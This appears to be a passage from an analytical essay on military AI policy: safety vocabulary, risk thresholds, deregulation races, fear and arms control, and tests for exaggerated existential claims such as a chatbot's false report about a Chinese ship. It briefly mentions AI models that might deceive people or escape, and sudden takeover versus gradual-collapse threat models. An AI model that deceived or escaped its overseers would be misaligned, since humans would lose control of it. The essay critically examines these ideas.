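| China | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) | AI is infrastructure that the state must keep stable |

Guo and Zhang conclude that governments can all endorse "AI safety" while regulating different things. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, which could cause misunderstandings in arms control talks. American negotiators might use "safety" to mean preventing software failures under stress, and their Chinese counterparts might hear a word that includes public order.

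The American result is much weaker than it looks in the table. A word that occurs once in a text falls into 15 successive windows as the program moves through the text. "Robustness" and "reliability" each fall into exactly 15 windows in the American texts, so each apparently occurs only once. The finding about what Americans mean by safety may therefore come from a single sentence. The European link between "safety" and "health" is far better supported, because the two words share 715 windows.

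Guo and Zhang acknowledge that officials may not act as the texts prescribe, and that the texts cover only a short period. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The AI Act exempts systems intended exclusively for military use, so the comparison is mostly about civilian rules. The most influential terms in those rules are conformity assessment in Europe, and education, employment and finance in the United States. Alarm about AI seems to have led mainly to ordinary administration in civilian policy. The waivers and classified annexes are in military policy.

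### How safe is safe enough?

Engineers who build dangerous machines need to know how much danger is acceptable. Chauncey Starr based his upper limit for nuclear power, 100 deaths a year per million people, on the risks people accept in everyday life. If all 340 million Americans faced that risk, his limit would allow 34,000 deaths a year, not far below the number killed on American roads.

Khlaaf and Myers West explain that Starr separated estimating a risk from deciding to accept it. Risk tolerance is how much danger a society will bear, and a risk threshold is the level above which somebody must act. Experts can calculate how likely an accident is, but Starr thought that in a democracy the public and its representatives, not the experts, decide what is acceptable.

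Starr also distinguished the risk to society from the risk to each individual. If society counts only total harm, 365 people each disabled for a day weigh the same as one person disabled for a year, but if it cares about individuals, the one person's year is worse. Starr believed that autocracies and armies lean towards counting total harm, while democracies weigh both. A leader who declares that the nation's survival is at stake pushes a democracy towards counting only total harm, because any one soldier or civilian matters little compared with the whole nation.

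Engineers turn a threshold into a requirement for a particular machine. Suppose a press jams dangerously once every five years, and each jam would kill the operator unless a safety switch worked. Without the switch, the operator's yearly risk of death is 20%. To meet Starr's limit of 0.01%, the switch must cut that risk by a factor of 2,000, so it may fail at most once in 2,000 jams. Industrial standards have four such levels of reliability, and this switch would need the second highest. Even the lowest requires a safety device to work at least 90% of the time. The builder then writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that this machine meets its requirement in the place where people will use it.

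Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of borrowing these terms without the discipline behind them. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for instance, uses a safety case to help set a target, but a safety case should prove that a system meets a target already set. Other developers propose to show that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but give no probability and do not define the catastrophe. Many also test a model's general abilities, whereas aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design, not "vehicles" in general. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was meant to work out how to evaluate such models for defence, also chose general tests. A unit for rapid experimentation then replaced it.

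They blame talk of a race with China and of speculative extinction risks. The race gives officials a reason to adopt AI before anyone has shown that it is safe enough. They think extinction talk has changed what developers mean by safety. Developers ask whether a model might one day deceive people or escape, whereas an engineer would ask how often a particular system, used in a particular headquarters, will target the wrong building.

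The first charge has better evidence than the second. Hegseth explicitly put speed ahead of alignment. But JD Vance was hardly swayed by extinction warnings when he told a 2025 summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Khlaaf and Myers West think AI developers made it easier for him to dismiss safety by using the word without its engineering meaning. They may be right, but he might have dismissed engineers' safety concerns just as readily. Anthropic fits the theory only in part, since its leaders warn of catastrophe but refused to allow fully autonomous weapons on the ordinary ground that the technology was too unreliable.

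Khlaaf and Myers West also reject human performance as a standard for military AI, because machines fail in different and less predictable ways. This is a good reason not to approve a system merely because its average performance matches a person's. But armed forces still have to identify targets somehow. Neither Maven (about 60% accurate in the Pentagon's 2024 figures) nor human analysts (84%) would reach even the 90% required at the lowest safety level. A commander can use a threshold to see that both are too unreliable to act on alone, but still needs to compare them to know which to improve or replace.

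Even these critics end by warning that military AI brings "existential risks that are very real and present". They seem to mean civilian deaths, which are grave but do not threaten humanity's existence.

### Deregulation on both sides

Khlaaf and Myers West write about engineering standards, and Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes a similar case about law. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. His title plays on mutual assured destruction. In his account, each government drops safeguards because it fears the other will get ahead, and both end up more exposed.

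American politicians and companies have made the argument openly. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In March 2025 OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that America would lose to China without the ban, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

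Abiri sees a comparable pattern in China, where President Xi Jinping has called AI a strategic technology. In July 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance, but they kept security assessments, mandatory algorithm registration and strict content controls. Abiri acknowledges that outsiders can only infer Beijing's motives from public statements and successive drafts. Regulators who only wanted economic growth might have made the same changes.

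He argues that the sacrifice delivers none of the benefits its supporters promise. They expect a lasting lead, but the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. They expect faster innovation, but clear rules can attract investors and reduce uncertainty for companies. They also expect more security, but weaker safeguards would also help people who want to launch cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

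The shrinking gap is weaker support for regulation than Abiri suggests, because someone who thinks that even a few months' lead could be decisive will see a shrinking gap as a reason to hurry. Abiri's case is stronger for rules that cause little delay. A law that makes companies report break-ins by their models hardly slows research, while a ban on training larger models would stop much of it. People who make the race argument can group both under "regulation" and reject the reporting law by citing the delay that the ban would cause.

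### When fear leads to restraint

Many people who warn of extinction want more regulation. In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) defend fear as a guide to policy. They cite the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that people can identify the evils they must avoid more easily than the goods they hope to achieve. They point out that fear of nuclear war built support for arms control, and that international pressure led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. They see similar possibilities now. American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a ban on "killer robots" shortly before the article appeared in July.

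Fear of an existential threat has been followed by both arms control and arms build-ups. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made leaders on both sides fear war itself, and within a year they had agreed on a direct communications link and a partial ban on nuclear tests. A few years earlier, American politicians had warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Americans feared that the Soviets would gain the upper hand, and the United States expanded its missile forces, although it was in fact ahead.

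Biological weapons were also easier to ban than military AI would be. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because germs were unreliable weapons and the country had nuclear ones. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme. Armed forces use AI every day, and software is easier to hide than a biological weapons plant. Fear is therefore more likely to produce narrow promises that require states to give up little, such as human control over nuclear launches, than a general ban.

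### Does extinction talk distract from present harm?

Critics often object that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of this objection into the claims that extinction talk increases hype and investment, and that the hype then distracts people from present harms. Each claim needs evidence. ChatGPT's success, for example, could explain both the investment and the fear of extinction.

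*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from these harms. The 10,800 participants were all in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain. Some read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in one newspaper's style so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were and how much they would matter.

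The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing such harms. In every group of the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

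One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of those tests would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). In the larger third experiment the effect disappeared, and the estimate was slightly positive. This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make the public stop caring about present harms.

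Years of such headlines might have a different effect. The experiments also focused on civilian problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses, so they do not show whether talk of extinction makes people care less about a mistaken air strike. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically take attention away from present ones.

Extinction warnings may affect the public less than both campaigners and critics assume. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that such warnings have not led to sustained public pressure, and that people worry more when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, the warnings do not distract the public much, but campaigners cannot count on fear of extinction to bring about regulation.

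Someone answering a survey can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a legislative committee with ten days for hearings has to leave some out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same limit in the experiments, which do not show how institutions set their agendas or distribute money and expertise. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

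Researchers could test this by comparing how committees divided their hearings and budgets before and after the extinction statement of May 2023. They would have to separate its effect from that of ChatGPT, which had come out six months earlier. For military AI, they could also track funding for the teams that look for civilians near targets. The Pentagon cut those teams before the strike on the Minab school, but nobody has shown that fear of extinction, or of losing to China, was the reason.

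## How have analysts told structural change from exaggeration?

Analysts can't judge whether a claim is exaggerated by whether it invokes survival, so they have tried other tests. Some look for the causes of a harm, some study how armed forces put inventions to use, and others consider whether a society could recover. Each test identifies one kind of exaggeration but can miss a real danger.

### Dangers that nobody chose

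Researchers often divide AI risk into accidents, in which a system does something nobody intended, and misuse, in which somebody uses it to do harm. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added a third category, structural risk, in which a technology creates danger by changing the situation in which people make decisions. Its example is the railways of 1914. On one account, interlocking timetables forced European armies to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped turn a crisis into a general war, although the trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered.

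AI could shorten decision times in a similar way. Suppose two rivals each allow 20 minutes to assess a warning of attack. One buys software that cuts this to 15 minutes. The other fears being slower and cuts its own time to ten, and they continue until both have five. No system has failed, and neither government wanted a five-minute deadline or gained an advantage from it. But a government that returned to 20 minutes on its own would fear being attacked before it had decided how to respond.

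Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether changing one person's or one government's behaviour would have made much difference. If not, better engineers and stricter punishments won't help much, and rivals have to change their behaviour together. They point out that asking why a slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the avalanche.

Competitive pressure can also contribute to an apparent accident. When a self-driving Uber car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. But engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors.

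The structural category is too broad, because almost anything fits it. The Uber crash was also an accident, since the engineers made a bad decision. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the category has vague boundaries if it means only risks with especially important structural causes. Claims that blame structure are also hard to refute, because the person making them doesn't have to name a culprit, a fault or a date. Calling a risk structural describes its cause but not its size. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were careful about this, and wrote that the plausibility of their own main example, AI that exposes second-strike forces, remained to be seen.

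### From invention to military power

Many exaggerated claims rest on the assumption that an invention leads directly to victory. Michael Horowitz argued against this in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which have many uses, rather than to a weapon such as a missile. The effect of such a technology depends on how armed forces adopt it. For example, the British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first wanted its planes mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare.

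Horowitz expects an innovation to spread slowly if it is expensive or threatens an organisation's elite. Project Maven was easy to adopt because software that sorts drone footage did not threaten pilots' careers. By contrast, the US armed forces never funded production of the X-47B, a drone that could take off from carriers and land on them by itself. Horowitz also says being first would matter more if the best military uses came from secret defence research or needed computing power that few could afford, because the leaders could then keep their advantage.

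If AI is an enabler, evidence about one use may reveal little about another. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) therefore ask people to name the system they mean.

But an enabler can produce a single decisive capability. A paper from OpenAI describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030, so that by 2040 navies have made progress that would have taken a century at the old pace. This is a thought experiment, not a forecast, but it shows a gap in Horowitz's comparison of AI to electricity, because AI could carry out research and electricity could not. He also limited his argument to narrow AI, built for a single task, whereas armed forces now use general language models.

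Even an army eager to use AI may lack what the technology needs. Jon Lindsay, in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. AI makes prediction easier, but decisions still require judgement. For example, AI can forecast rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet. Companies have succeeded with AI where they had plenty of data and clear goals. Both are harder to get in war, because wars are rare, enemies deliberately do the unexpected, and people on the same side disagree about what they want.

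Lindsay recalled the American plan in the 1980s for an automatic missile shield. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel, partly because nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the one battle in which it had to work. Lindsay advised readers to "prepare to be disappointed" and expected AI to do best in logistics, administration and other military work that resembles peacetime business.

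Later evidence only partly supports him. Most use of GenAI.mil is clerical, as he would have predicted. But AI has also spread to combat, and war can supply data. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) describes a Ukrainian programme that lets foreign arms makers test products at the front and see immediately how they perform.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar argument to the whole economy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Researchers may find a new method quickly, but companies need longer to build products from it, and organisations need longer still to change how they work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving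 quickly, but they still think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its progress on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents wrote.

Adoption has been faster than this view might suggest. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a survey in which 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, nearly double the share who used personal computers three years after their introduction. By 2026, 31% of American adults said they interacted with AI several times a day. More than half of the Pentagon's staff tried GenAI.mil in its first nine months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and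 Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that more capable systems might learn on the job and solve the problems that delay their own adoption. If so, past technologies would be a poor guide.

Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point, objects that armies have less reason for caution with AI than civilian users do. He notes that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for military AI. Doctors hesitate to use untested tools partly because patients can sue them. An army's mistakes often harm foreign civilians, secrecy hides those mistakes, and fear of a rival encourages haste. In 2025 the Pentagon gave four competing AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, so it could tolerate some of them failing. According to Sullivan, AI tools helped Israel go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day, or 730 times as many.

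Still, opening accounts on a chatbot platform does not reorganise an army. When the Pentagon struck Minab, it had new targeting software but a target database from the 1980s. The benefits of AI may have to wait for slow reforms, but AI can cause harm as soon as people rely on it. Lindsay, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore give good reasons to doubt promises that AI will bring a quick victory, but little reassurance about AI errors.

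### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Most accounts of existential risk from AI describe a sudden disaster, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and proposes an accumulative alternative, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

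Her example is set in 2040. Years of propaganda, surveillance, hacking and job losses caused by AI have destroyed trust and made economies unstable. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. An analyst who checked each AI system separately would find none with the power to end civilisation, and would miss the danger.

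Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is evidence that a shock can reach the whole world, but not that the world can't recover from one.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario only makes matters worse, and that society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. This is slightly unfair, since Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, but the overall trend in her account is still downward. In an invented example, disruptions destroy 5% of a society's remaining ability to cope each year, which leaves 36% after 20 years (0.95<sup>20</sup>). If repairs reduce the net loss to 1% a year, 82% is left (0.99<sup>20</sup>). Anyone who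 predicts a gradual collapse therefore has to measure the repairs as well as the damage. Kasirzadeh wants regulators to watch for critical thresholds but doesn't say where they are.

Jedlička doesn't expect public reactions to AI to be calm or always helpful. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before anyone builds it, because people act on what they believe. In the same way, a false rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money.

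### Five questions

Morris (2026), in *VET*, classifies statements about AI by valence, effectiveness and trajectory, in order to recognise hype, doom, denial and "normalcy". This helps to identify the kind of story a speaker is telling, but a story that sounds like doom may still be true. Five questions drawn from the work above test a claim more directly:

1. What exactly is threatened?
2. Which step does AI change, compared with no AI?
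3. Is the use fielded or only proposed?
4. Can it be reversed?
5. What observation would count against the claim?

The last question matters most for structural and gradual dangers, which are easy to assert and hard to refute. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre applied it to the term "arms race" by comparing military spending with a numerical threshold.

The claims about the Chinese ship show how quickly a warning can escalate. CNN's source said the false report had "almost started a war". The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* changed this to "almost started World War III" and attributed the phrase to CNN. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, published in The Intercept on 28 September, Biddle (2026) wrote that the use of AI in the incident "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species".

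Researchers at the AI Now Institute warn that routine AI tools can bring risks into defence systems, and that military AI poses existential risks. Together, these warnings imply that office chatbots endanger national survival, though few people say so outright. Hegseth believes that adopting AI too slowly is the greater danger, and his strategy also covers office software.

The claim about warning systems comes from an opinion article on Common Dreams, a progressive American news site. The article predicts that AI will speed up the analysis of a suspected missile attack and greatly increase the chance of a tragic error.

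| Question | The ship incident could have led to extinction | Office chatbots endanger national survival | AI-supported warning raises nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is threatened? | The human species | A country's independence | The many people a nuclear war would kill |
| Which step does AI change? | It produced a false report and made it look official | It speeds up paperwork but adds errors and a way in for hackers | It speeds up analysis and may replace independent checks |
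| Fielded or proposed? | Fielded, and the error happened | Fielded, with over a million users | Not publicly known |
| Reversible? | A boarding mostly is, extinction is not | Mostly, but stolen secrets stay stolen | Yes before a launch, but neither side may want to slow down alone |
| What would count against it? | Proof that a routine check reliably stops such reports | An army that loses its chatbots for weeks and works as well as before | Exercises in which crews with AI catch more false alarms and decide no sooner |

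### What survives of each claim

Biddle's sentence is literally true, because any clash between nuclear powers could lead to a nuclear war that could conceivably end humanity. But the same was true of the *Yinhe* incident in 1993, which involved no AI. If the Americans had boarded the ship in 2026, the chance of extinction would have been 1 in 40,000, using the invented figures from earlier (a 5% chance of a major fight, a 5% chance that the fight turns nuclear and a 1% chance that nuclear war ends humanity). If the first two figures were 30% each, it would have been about 1 in 1,100. The 1% figure, which has nothing to do with the chatbot, reduces the result more than either of the others.

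A chatbot's mistake, made under human supervision, still brought American forces close to a confrontation with another nuclear power. Biddle is right that this deserves attention alongside the fear of AI with bad intentions. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports a source's complaint that there is no real guidance on how human involvement in AI targeting will prevent civilian deaths. That lack of guidance is a serious problem even if humanity's survival was never in much danger.

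A chatbot's mistakes in most office work cannot make a country lose its independence. The danger begins when a document or a password leaves the office. The report about the ship was a written document, and people planned an armed operation around it. This supports a narrower claim, that an office tool can cause serious military harm if officers act on its output without checking the sources. Dependence on a particular chatbot is also easier to reverse than the original claim implies, since the Pentagon moved most of its classified AI work away from Anthropic in about six months.

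Hegseth's opposite claim is no better supported when applied to office software. No country is known to have lost its independence because its officials lacked chatbots. Horowitz's history of the aircraft carrier supports the weaker claim that an armed force can lose its superiority if it keeps using a new technology in old ways.

The Common Dreams article is careless in places. It calls Maven the decision-maker in the Minab strike, though nothing published so far has shown this, and it treats AI in nuclear decision-making as an established fact. But it accepts that AI isn't meant to make the final decision to launch, and its main argument doesn't depend on AI doing so.

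Whether faster analysis is dangerous depends on what happens to the time it saves. According to the article, land-based missiles take about 30 minutes to arrive, and some launched from submarines take as little as five. Suppose analysts need 12 minutes to assess a warning of land-based missiles, and AI cuts this to four. Leaders gain eight minutes to think if their deadline stays the same, but none if the armed forces make the deadline eight minutes earlier. They are worse off if the analysts have also stopped looking at the original radar data.

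AI-supported warning therefore raises nuclear risk only if it shortens the time for a decision or removes an independent check, and doesn't prevent enough false alarms to compensate. A government can keep its own independent checks without anyone else's agreement. Preserving decision time is harder, because a government that fears its rival will decide faster has a reason to give that time up.
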